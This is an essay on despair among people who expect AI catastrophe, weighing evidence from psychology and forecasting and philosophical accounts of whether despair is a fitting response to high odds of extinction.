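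If people work the same way, a researcher who has become passive after years of bad news may not have drawn any conclusion about the odds of catastrophe. Arguing with her about p(doom) would then be less useful than giving her work where she can see her actions change the result. This fits Karnofsky's argument for concrete projects with clear feedback, and it may explain why some people in the 2026 survey felt better once they started working on the problem.

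The analogy has a serious weakness. People who expect catastrophe reached that belief largely through arguments, which rats cannot do, and many have never experienced anything like repeated shocks. Someone can also have plenty of control over her daily work and still believe, perhaps correctly, that the world will end. The rat experiments show how a feeling of control might protect her ability to work, but not that she has any control over the outcome.

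### Letting go of a goal

Giving up can also be healthy. Carsten Wrosch, a psychologist at Concordia University in Montreal, studies what happens when people can't reach a goal. He and his colleagues use a questionnaire to measure two tendencies. Goal disengagement is how easily someone stops working toward an unattainable goal and feeling committed to it. Goal reengagement is how readily they find something else worth pursuing.

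In *Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals* (2003), Wrosch and colleagues reported three studies. In one study of 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer, those who found it easier to drop unreachable goals and take up new ones had fewer symptoms of depression. In 2007, Gregory Miller and Wrosch followed 90 teenage girls for a year and found that a blood marker of inflammation rose more in girls who had trouble giving up unreachable goals.

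The average effects are small. Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath (2020) combined 31 samples in *Goal adjustment capacities and quality of life*. Disengagement correlated with quality of life at 0.08 and reengagement at 0.19, so they account for less than 1% and about 4% of the differences in quality of life between people. In groups at risk of depression, people who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms. Nearly all this research is correlational, and people who are already happy may find it easier to move on.

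Yudkowsky's proposal asks people to stop treating survival as the test of whether their work was worthwhile, and to adopt small gains in humanity's odds as a new goal. The evidence is better for the second part. It suggests that people who give up on survival without adopting another goal will gain very little, and that those already close to depression could get worse.

This research is difficult to apply to "dying with dignity" for two reasons. Wrosch's questionnaire counts reduced effort as part of letting go, whereas Yudkowsky wants people to keep doing much the same work. The studies also measure health and wellbeing, not how much people achieve. They support the hope that changing the goal would make a pessimist feel somewhat better, but they don't show whether she would then do more alignment research.

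They also concern goals that people really can't reach. A runner should probably stop training for the Olympics after ruining a knee, but not after spraining an ankle. Nobody has shown that human survival is out of reach. If the true chance of survival is 30%, people who let go of that goal emotionally may lose a source of energy they still need, which is what AI_WAIFU feared when rejecting the new goal.

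An older experiment is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, since it kept the work the same and changed only the goal. Albert Bandura and Dale Schunk (1981) gave 40 children who were bad at subtraction 42 pages of exercises over seven sessions. They suggested that some children aim to finish six pages per session and that others aim to finish all 42 by the end. Of the rest, some got the exercises without a goal and others got no exercises. The children with the six-page goal learned the most, became the most confident and were the most willing to do more subtraction afterwards.

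This supports the idea that people work better when they can see themselves succeeding in stages. But any of the children could have finished the 42 pages by meeting the six-page goals, whereas ten years of small gains in humanity's odds may still end in extinction. Researchers also can't count their progress the way the children could count pages, because nobody can measure how many bits a piece of alignment research has added to those odds. The nearest equivalent for a researcher is probably a concrete result, such as a test that detects lies in a model's answers.

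Low mood may help people give up goals they can't reach. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Bloom guesses that depression often comes from feeling stuck, with motivation fading because the current plan won't work. Wrosch and Miller (2009) found some support for a similar idea in a study that followed 97 teenage girls for about a year and a half. Girls with more depressive symptoms at the start became better at giving up unattainable goals, and those who became better at this had fewer symptoms later. A researcher who has felt unmotivated for a month might therefore have reason to ask whether her current project is hopeless before she concludes that everything is hopeless.

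### Whether low mood makes people more accurate

Some people who expect catastrophe might take comfort in the idea that sad people see the world as it is. This idea comes from a 1979 experiment in which Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students how much control they had over a green light. Students could press a button or not, and in some versions this made no difference to the light. Depressed students judged their control fairly accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it, especially when the light came on often. Psychologists called this "depressive realism".

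Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the idea again in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. Their preregistered study used a similar task and a separate test of overconfidence. They found no evidence that people with more depressive symptoms were less likely to overestimate their control or to be overconfident. Among the online workers, those with more symptoms were, if anything, more likely to overestimate their control.

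An earlier review by Michael Moore and David Fresco (2012) combined 75 studies of 7,305 people and found that people with and without depression were both too positive on average. Depressed people were less positively biased, but by only 0.07 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less positively biased than a randomly chosen person without depression about 52% of the time.

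Judging a light is also very different from predicting the future. Daniel Strunk and colleagues (2006) asked people to predict events in their own lives over the following month and then checked what had happened. People with more depressive symptoms were too pessimistic. This fits Bloom's experience that all his predictions seem to get worse when he is depressed.

Strunk's result doesn't show whether the mood caused the gloomy predictions, but experiments that change people's mood suggest that it can. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had people read a newspaper story about a death and then estimate how many people die from various causes. A sad story raised their estimates for all kinds of risks, including ones unrelated to the story. A researcher who has just lost a parent may therefore become more pessimistic about AI without learning anything new about it.

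Fear and anger can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. Two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues randomly assigned 973 Americans to prompts that made them feel afraid or angry about terrorism. The frightened people gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry ones, even for unrelated risks such as getting the flu. So the parent who drew energy from fury at AI companies might think catastrophe less likely than a frightened colleague with the same information would.

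These findings don't show that a particular person's 90% estimate of catastrophe is wrong. A depressed forecaster can be right, and people without depression tend to be too optimistic. But despair gives nobody special insight, and someone who has felt low for months has a reason to check their estimate. One way is to record their p(doom) and mood every week. If the estimate rises from 60% to 85% in weeks when their mood is low and nothing important has happened in AI, mood is probably the cause.

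Bloom's second claim about judgment is that certainty of doom can feel easier than uncertainty. Archy de Berker and colleagues (2016) found something similar when 45 volunteers played a computer game in which they guessed whether there was a snake under a rock. Whenever there was a snake, they received a painful shock to the hand. Volunteers were most stressed when the chance of a snake was 50%, and less stressed when they knew the shock was coming. So people who expect catastrophe could get some relief from rounding 90% up to 100%.

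Bloom also recalls research showing that people prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain but less bad one. But people choosing between losses often prefer the uncertain option, even when it is worse on average. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) offered 95 people a hypothetical choice between losing 3,000 for certain and taking an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and 92% chose the gamble, which has an expected loss of 3,200.

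Together, these two tendencies could be dangerous for a pessimist. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of survival still has something to lose from a reckless scheme. If she rounds that chance down to zero to feel calmer, the loss looks certain to her, and people are most drawn to bad gambles when they face a certain loss. No experiment has followed anyone through both steps, and hypothetical bets about money may be a poor guide to decisions made over years. But despair could plausibly lead even someone who feels calm to the desperate plans Yudkowsky warned about.

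### What the forecasting record tests

Comparing forecasts with what happened is a natural way to check whether mood has distorted them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

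The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found. Even Todd, who was more bullish about AI than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

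"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the top score on a hard mathematics benchmark at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were fairly close on most other benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

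Still, people who expected fast AI progress have clearly been closer to right, including many who expect catastrophe. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in "AI 2027", the scenario in which AI kills most people in 2030. People who dismissed "AI 2027" in 2025 for predicting too much too soon now have reason to take its forecasts of AI progress more seriously.

Rapid AI progress doesn't show that people who expect catastrophe are right about what superintelligence would do. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2035. The first thinks it would have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe and the second thinks 10%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 45% and 5%. After a year of rapid progress, both raise the chance of superintelligence to 90%, which raises their overall estimates to 81% and 9%. Both have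 good reason to be more worried, but nothing they have seen shows which of them is right about the effects of superintelligence.

Faster progress could also change the second step, because it leaves less time to solve alignment. But AI that can prove famous theorems may also be able to do useful alignment research, as Karnofsky hoped. Which effect is larger depends on the same technical questions the two people already disagreed about.

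Researchers have used a large forecasting tournament to look for a more direct link between accuracy and views about extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts in the field had given 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

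But accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with worry about existential risk. This evidence is limited, because most of the questions weren't about AI and the groups differed very little in overall accuracy. Participants had also been too optimistic about clean technology, so underestimating AI wasn't part of a general tendency to expect too little change.

The tournament shows where some low estimates of risk should be reconsidered. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI exists by 2030, while experts gave 9%. A forecaster who considered extinction unlikely mainly because she expected AGI to be far off should now be more worried, but one who expected AGI soon and thought alignment would be manageable has much less reason to change her mind.

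Predictions of extinction are also unusually hard to score, because people can see a predicted date pass without extinction, but nobody would be around to record a correct prediction. Each year that people survive is weak evidence against those who expected extinction soon, but it says little against those who think the danger begins only when superintelligence exists.

The two sides could test their disagreement sooner by making predictions about alignment. For example, each could predict how often the best models two years from now will deceive the people monitoring them, and whether the main methods of preventing deception will work better or worse as models become more capable. A pessimist who kept getting these predictions right would have much better evidence for catastrophe than one who had only predicted how fast AI would improve.

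## Is the despair fitting?

A pessimist may check their forecast for the influence of mood and still think catastrophe is very likely. Surveys and experiments can't settle whether despair is then the correct response, because the question is partly about what despair is. Philosophers have written about it mostly in connection with climate change, and some of their arguments don't apply to AI because the odds and the number of people involved are so different.

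### Why a harmful emotion can still be fitting

In a 2000 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson pointed out that people who call an emotion "appropriate" may mean either that it is fitting or that it is morally acceptable. Envy is fitting when a rival really has something good that the envious person lacks, but the same envy might not be morally acceptable. Yao, a philosopher who regards the paper as canonical, calls these assessments "logically distinct". D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion misrepresents its object because it would be morally wrong to feel it. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny, making amusement fitting, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused.

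People can make the same mistake about an emotion's practical effects. D'Arms and Jacobson imagine a rich, generous friend who is touchy about his wealth and stops giving presents to anyone he suspects of envying him. This gives his friends an excellent reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

The same goes for despair. If it made every alignment researcher half as productive, they would have a strong reason to avoid it, but that wouldn't show whether humanity's survival is out of reach. Despair also wouldn't become fitting if it made them work twice as hard.

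In conversation, people easily switch from asking whether an emotion is fitting to asking whether it is useful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rodriguez asked Greenberg how much anxiety would be proportionate to problems as large as extinction. He replied that vigilance prepares people for drastic action but harms them if it never stops, and that constant vigilance doesn't maximise performance, which is why Olympic athletes rest. This is good advice, but someone could follow it and still not know whether their fear was proportionate.

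D'Arms and Jacobson also point out that an emotion can be the wrong kind for its object, or the right kind but too strong or too weak. A man who sobs for a week over a dented car is right that something bad has happened but overestimates how bad it is. Despair about AI catastrophe is unlikely to be too strong, since few losses could be greater, but it may be the wrong kind of emotion for a loss that hasn't happened and may never happen.

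### The argument for despair

The case for despair has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Despair presents something deeply valued as lost or out of reach.
2. Humanity's survival, with some control over its own future, is deeply valued.
3. So despair about AI catastrophe is fitting if that kind of survival is out of reach.

Almost everyone accepts the second premise, though one respondent at the 2026 summit thought disempowerment might not be bad. Someone who agreed with that respondent could fittingly despair about extinction but not about losing control to AI. It is harder to say how unlikely something has to be before it counts as out of reach, and philosophers disagree.

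Menges and Altehenger give the least demanding account of despair in *The Value of Climate Despair* (2025), where a despairing person thinks that a great loss has already happened, or that it is certain or very likely. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *Climate Change: Against Despair* (2014), treats despair as the opposite of hope. Strictly speaking, she thinks people despair when they decide that what they hoped for is impossible. But such people often mean that it is "extremely unlikely", so she uses the word "despair" for both judgments.

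*Guises of Despair* (Han-Pile, 2025) gives the most demanding account of despair. In the kind most relevant to a future catastrophe, a person can't stop wanting something of great value but believes that nobody can bring it about and that it won't happen on its own.

None of these philosophers discusses AI, but their definitions give different results when applied to three possible chances of catastrophe:

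| What a despairing person believes about survival | 25% | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is very unlikely or impossible (Menges and Altehenger) | Not fitting | Fitting | Fitting |
| It is extremely unlikely or impossible (McKinnon) | Not fitting | Borderline | Fitting |
| It is impossible (Han-Pile) | Not fitting | Not fitting | Not fitting |

### A 25% chance of catastrophe

At the lowest figure, which was the median answer at the summit, despair is not fitting under any of the three definitions. At those odds, humanity will probably keep what a despairing person treats as lost.

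Fear fits a 25% p(doom) much better than despair does. If a girl is about to have an operation that one child in four doesn't survive, her parents may be more frightened than they have ever been, and rightly so. But it would be a mistake to mourn her already, because she will probably survive. Their fear may hurt as much as mourning would, so someone with a 25% p(doom) can also feel terrible without making a mistake.

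Someone who gives that figure and still feels despair may be thinking of a different loss. Menges and Altehenger distinguish despair about an expected loss from despair about one that has already happened, such as the deaths in the floods around Valencia in October 2024. A mother with a 25% p(doom) can no longer take it for granted that her son will grow old. She may be right to despair of getting that confidence back soon, though her son will probably live.

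Conditional forecasts can also mislead people into despair. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 70% if nobody slows AI development and 10% if governments do, and considers the two scenarios equally likely. Their overall estimate is 40%. If they feel as though it were 70%, they are ignoring the possibility that governments slow development.

### Bloom's comparison with a dying relative

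Bloom, who put the chance that everyone dies at perhaps 90–95%, compared his situation to having a terminally ill relative whose recovery would be quite surprising. No known treatment works, but an experimental one might turn up, or he might develop one himself.

The comparison supports the lower bar. About 3% of Americans diagnosed with pancreatic cancer that has already spread to distant organs are alive five years later. If a woman despairs because her husband has just received this diagnosis, nobody would say she has misunderstood his condition because 3% of patients live that long. If a 3% chance doesn't make her despair unfitting, it's hard to see how a 5% chance could make Bloom's unfitting.

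Menges and Altehenger also think that, apart from a few "incorrigible optimists", people suffer in much the same way whether they think a loved one's survival is impossible or just very unlikely. This is weaker support, since people may feel the same only because they round 95% up to 100%, which Bloom admits to being tempted to do.

The comparison is less helpful for understanding how anyone knows the odds. Doctors get the 3% figure by counting what happened to thousands of patients, while Bloom's estimate rests on arguments about something that has never happened. If the hospital had mixed up two scans and the husband was healthy, his wife's despair would have been reasonable, given what the doctor told her, but it would not have fit his actual condition.

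In the same way, Bloom's despair is fitting only if his forecast is roughly right, and most people who study the risk professionally think it is much too high. So anyone who wants to convince him that his despair is misplaced has to argue with him about AI.

Even if he is right about the odds, despair may not be the only fitting response. Nguyen points out in *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* that two people can want the same outcome and agree on its probability, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The woman whose husband has cancer might despair on Tuesday night and feel hopeful on Wednesday as she looks for drug trials. Her attention has moved from his likely death to his possible recovery, but she need not have changed her estimate or made a mistake on either day.

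Nguyen also discusses Jakob Huber's view that the difference lies in whether people can see a way to the outcome and consider it a real possibility. Two researchers might both put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. One thinks nearly all the remaining 5% depends on an international halt to AI development, which she can imagine in some detail. The other has no idea where his 5% would come from and includes it only because he might be wrong. She can hope more easily than he can.

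### A one-in-a-thousand chance of survival

Even if catastrophe is 99.9% likely, despair is unfitting by Han-Pile's definition, because survival remains possible. She also argues that people in despair always misuse their ability to weigh evidence, and that if they are right about the odds, it is only by luck. In earlier work, she and the philosopher Robert Stern argued that despairing people overlook or play down reasons to think they could still get what they want, and so miss chances to act. That would be a serious fault in anyone whose best hope is to notice an unexpected chance.

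Han-Pile's evidence includes the long letter that Oscar Wilde wrote in prison in 1897 to his former lover, Lord Alfred Douglas. Two years earlier, Wilde had described Douglas as perfection. In the letter, feeling abandoned, he describes him as having no talent or moral worth. Biographers suggest that Douglas was no saint, but also not as bad as the letter claims, and she concludes that Wilde saw him no more clearly in despair than he had when in love.

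The case is striking, but Wilde was writing about someone who had hurt him and may have wanted to clear his own name. A researcher who despairs over a forecast has different temptations.

Han-Pile and Stern also considered a case in which despair looks correct. In Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, a mother leaves her family in order to die after civilisation has collapsed. Han-Pile and Stern decided that she isn't in despair, because she hopes for death and this hope gives her the strength to act. If philosophers can reclassify every sound judgment of hopelessness in this way, they can much more easily claim that despair is always mistaken. Han-Pile warns against concluding from this one case that nobody is ever right to despair.

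If despair were fitting only when a good outcome is strictly impossible, most ordinary despair would also be ruled out. A fisherman's boat disappears in a storm, and ten years later his wife has heard nothing. He could be alive on some remote coast, but few people would call her despair a mistake for that reason. If her despair is fitting, then a true 99.9% chance of catastrophe would make despair about AI fitting too.

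However, few people's overall estimate should be that high. The Secular Solstice speech *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* distinguishes the probability that someone's best model gives from their overall probability, which also has to allow for whatever the model leaves out. The researcher who gives humanity a 0.1% chance if alignment is very hard, but about 3% overall, is ignoring her doubts about her model if she feels as though the chance were 0.1%. Her despair may well be fitting at 3% too, so correcting the mistake might change her plans more than her feelings.

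The speech also uses the phrase "emotional underflow". In computing, underflow happens when a number is too small for the machine to store, so it may be rounded to zero. Feelings probably underflow at much larger numbers, since hardly anyone could feel the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.001% chance of survival. This rounding makes little difference to whether despair is fitting, but it matters a great deal for decisions, because work that raised humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.1% would multiply it by a hundred.

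### Whether one person can make a difference

McKinnon's paper is mainly about people who despair of their own contribution. They care about climate change but don't cut their emissions, because they think either that nothing they could do would make a difference or that they are unable to make the cuts. She argues that both judgments are mistaken.

She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Shelly Kagan to answer people who say their actions make no difference. A victim is attached to a torture machine with a thousand switches. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to notice, but all thousand together cause terrible pain. Nobody who flips a single switch seems to do any harm.

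Kagan replies that this is impossible. The victim reports no pain before anyone has touched a switch and pain after the thousandth, so the report must change at some switch, and that switch makes a noticeable difference. McKinnon applies this to emissions, arguing that at least one person's emissions must have made the climate noticeably worse and that nobody can know theirs won't do the same. Cutting one's own emissions might therefore help, and she thinks this possibility is enough to replace despair with hope.

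McKinnon counts judgments of extreme improbability as despair, but this argument shows only that making a difference is possible. Someone who thinks their chance of making a difference is one in a million can accept every step of the argument and still despair.

AI researchers can often make a stronger argument that their individual work matters, because there are so few of them. Suppose 3,000 people work on preventing catastrophe and together raise humanity's chance of survival from 2% to 5%. The average contribution is 0.001 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that equals 80,000 lives saved in expectation. A member of this group could reasonably despair about the outcome, since catastrophe is still 95% likely, but not about whether the work is worth doing.

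The calculation assumes the 3,000 people achieve something together. Kagan's argument similarly works only if everyone already agrees that the thousand switches cause pain. Neither argument will persuade a pessimist who thinks the whole field has added nothing to humanity's chances. Alignment research can also backfire, whereas flipping one of Kagan's switches can only increase the pain. For instance, a better way of making models follow instructions may also make them more profitable and speed up the race to build stronger ones.

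McKinnon gives a different answer to people who say they are unable to help, based on the philosopher David Estlund's definition of ability. He says that a person is able to do something if, by trying and not giving up, she would tend to succeed. On this definition, a researcher who can't bring herself to open a paper is still able to read it, since she would manage if she kept trying.

McKinnon makes an exception for addiction and for psychological incapacities such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Severe depression and burnout probably qualify too. An exhausted researcher may therefore be right that she can't help this month but wrong to think she never will.

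McKinnon's arguments against despair about one's own work are fairly strong, at least for people who think the field as a whole has some effect. They give no reason not to despair about the outcome, and she doesn't claim that they do. She says that anyone who hopes to stop climate change single-handedly should give up that hope. Menges and Altehenger also distinguish despair about one's own powerlessness from their subject, which is despair about the harm and about humanity's failure to prevent it.

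Nguyen thinks despair can be fitting even if individual actions help, because despair represents a situation as "closed off to intervention". Climate change may seem closed because its causes and effects are far apart, its scale is overwhelming, and people easily deceive themselves about their part in it. AI is similar in one respect, since an engineer who persuades her company to be more careful may find that a rival has used the delay to take the lead.

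But much of Nguyen's argument shows only that these features weaken people's power to act, not that they remove it. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* saw a joint slowdown as a possible way out. Their situation would justify frustration, and perhaps a feeling of powerlessness, but despair about the outcome would fit only if they had good reason to think the joint slowdown would fail too.

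McKinnon ends by arguing that despair is harmful, using the example of a climber who has to jump over a crevasse and doesn't know whether she can. Believing that she can improves her odds, so she does better to jump believing it. As McKinnon says, the argument concerns hope's instrumental value, and it doesn't show that a climber who despairs has misjudged the gap.

Still, the usefulness of despair can affect whether it is fitting. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of survival if the people working on the problem continue, and a 5% chance if most of them quit in despair. Despair isn't clearly fitting while they keep working, but if enough of them feel it and leave, it becomes fitting for everyone. One person's despair can hardly have this effect, but despair across a field of a few thousand people might.

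### Despairing of the outcome without giving up

People can despair of an outcome and still work for it. McKinnon's example is someone who thinks her aim is hopeless but continues because she promised a loved one, now dead, that she would never give up. Menges and Altehenger mention the sociologist Deborah Gould's research on 1980s American AIDS activists, who despaired as their friends and lovers died. Gould thinks this despair drove some of them to abandon conventional methods and take creative risks.

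Whether to keep working to prevent catastrophe depends on what the effort can achieve, what sacrifices it requires and what else the person could do. This is a separate question from whether despair is fitting. A 5% chance of saving everyone may be an excellent reason to keep working, even if despair is a fitting response to those odds.

In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky tells readers to continue the effort, but his advice on how to feel about the outcome is harder to classify. Han-Pile distinguishes despair from resignation, in which a person stops wanting what they can't have. When Yudkowsky tells readers not to set their hearts on survival and to put their emotions into something achievable, he seems to recommend a kind of resignation. But he also refuses to pretend he doesn't regret the death of his planet.

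He probably wants people to keep caring about survival and to be able to work without expecting it. So although he expresses something very close to despair in the post, he doesn't tell readers to cultivate despair.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish sees the post's framing as a way to stay motivated and avoid reasoning errors, but these practical benefits don't bear on whether despair is fitting.

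A person can be right to despair of one thing and still have others to protect. The Irish Times (2022) describes McKinnon's example of a small population left on a ravaged island. They could build the largest bonfire in human history and dance naked around it, or share their resources so that some of the remaining thousands survive. She uses the comparison to show that people can still tell better from worse after losing nearly everything.

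This applies quite well to permanent disempowerment, since AI systems in control of the world might treat people well or badly. It can't apply after extinction, when nobody would be left to choose, but it does apply to the years before, which is why Bloom can despair about the future and still care about giving his daughter a good childhood.

### What Scheffler's doomsday can show

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a long life while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that most people would react with deep dismay and lose interest in many of their projects. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler expects much the same reaction if humanity became infertile and died out gradually, with nobody's life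 cut short.

Unlike the reader in Scheffler's examples, people who expect AI catastrophe expect to die in it themselves, perhaps within a few years, and nearly all of them think it might not happen. When one of them despairs, it's hard to tell how much of the feeling is about humanity and how much is about losing their own life and their family. Scheffler's examples leave the reader's lifespan unchanged, so they suggest that people also care about humanity continuing after they are gone. This supports the second premise of the argument for despair. But the end is certain in both examples, so they are little help in judging whether a 5% chance of survival is enough to make despair unfitting.

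Predicting that people will react a certain way doesn't by itself show that they have good reason to. Most people would be afraid if a large, harmless spider ran up their arm, but their fear wouldn't make it dangerous. People also accept other inevitable endings quite calmly. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, yet hardly anyone loses interest in cancer research because of it.

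Perhaps the timing explains the difference, or perhaps people would be wrong to lose interest in either case. Susan Wolf, replying to Scheffler, used this kind of comparison to question whether the dismay he predicts would be reasonable. She thought that people facing the end might still find purpose in caring for one another. To choose between these views, we need to work out whether particular projects depend on a long human future. The cancer researcher's work probably does, but a nurse who relieves pain today would have as much reason to continue as before.

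### Whether feelings should match the state of the world

In "Detach the Grim-o-Meter", an essay he wrote years before the 2022 post, Soares argued that people shouldn't let their mood follow the state of the world. He thinks many people have an internal gauge of how grim things are and feel obliged to keep it accurate, like a film detective who becomes grimmer as a kidnapped child gets into more danger. He advises them to set the gauge by the task in front of them instead, so they can be grim when the work gets hard and relaxed when they have a chance to rest.

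He argues partly that our emotional gauge has perhaps seven settings, twelve at most, and that no such scale could register the suffering of billions of people and the danger to humanity's future. This is true, but it doesn't show that a grim mood is inaccurate. A thermometer marked only "cold", "warm" and "hot" can't give the exact temperature of a furnace, but it is still correct when it reads "hot".

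His other arguments are about whether grimness is useful. If people's grimness always matched the danger, it would stay at its maximum until humanity was safe, which he thinks would be neither fun nor useful. He also says that grimness exists to help people concentrate when they need to. These arguments are stronger, and they would still apply if extinction were certain. But they assume that people can choose how grim to feel, and one reader who agreed with the essay asked for help because they couldn't.

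Rationalists have also long given the opposite advice, which is to let feelings match reality. In an early essay on the virtues of a rational person, Yudkowsky described a piece of iron approaching someone's face. The person's fear is a mistake if they wrongly believe the iron is hot, and so is their calm if they wrongly believe it is cool.

This is a statement about fittingness. It means people should correct a feeling by checking the facts, but it doesn't cover how often they should think about the iron. Bloom mixes the question of whether a feeling is fitting with the question of whether it is useful when he tells readers that feeling awful about doom is okay and even "appropriate". The feeling is fitting if his forecast is right. But his reason for not fighting it is that fighting makes it worse, which is an argument about usefulness.

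Some philosophers think that fitting emotions are worth having for their own sake. Menges and Altehenger argue that someone who feels how bad a friend's death is recognises the loss more fully than someone who judges it bad but feels nothing. Nguyen, following the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, adds that having to suppress a fitting emotion in order to be effective is a real burden. Nguyen's example is a climate scientist who despairs but has to sound calm so that politicians will listen. Many AI safety researchers are probably in the same position, so colleagues who tell them to cheer up for the sake of the work may not realise how much they are asking.

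But even if despair has this value, nobody has to feel it all the time. The philosopher Berislav Marušić was puzzled that his grief for his mother faded fairly soon, though she was still dead and mattered to him no less. If people had to feel a fitting emotion for as long as the reason for it lasted, they would have to grieve for every dead friend for the rest of their lives. Menges and Altehenger also say that someone may have good reasons to avoid or overcome fitting despair, for instance if it keeps them from doing something important or leads to depression.

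Soares's advice is therefore compatible with the advice to match reality, as long as people detach their mood but not their judgment. A researcher who is right that catastrophe is 95% likely can cry about it on Sunday evening and laugh at a colleague's funny joke on Monday morning, and both reactions are fitting.
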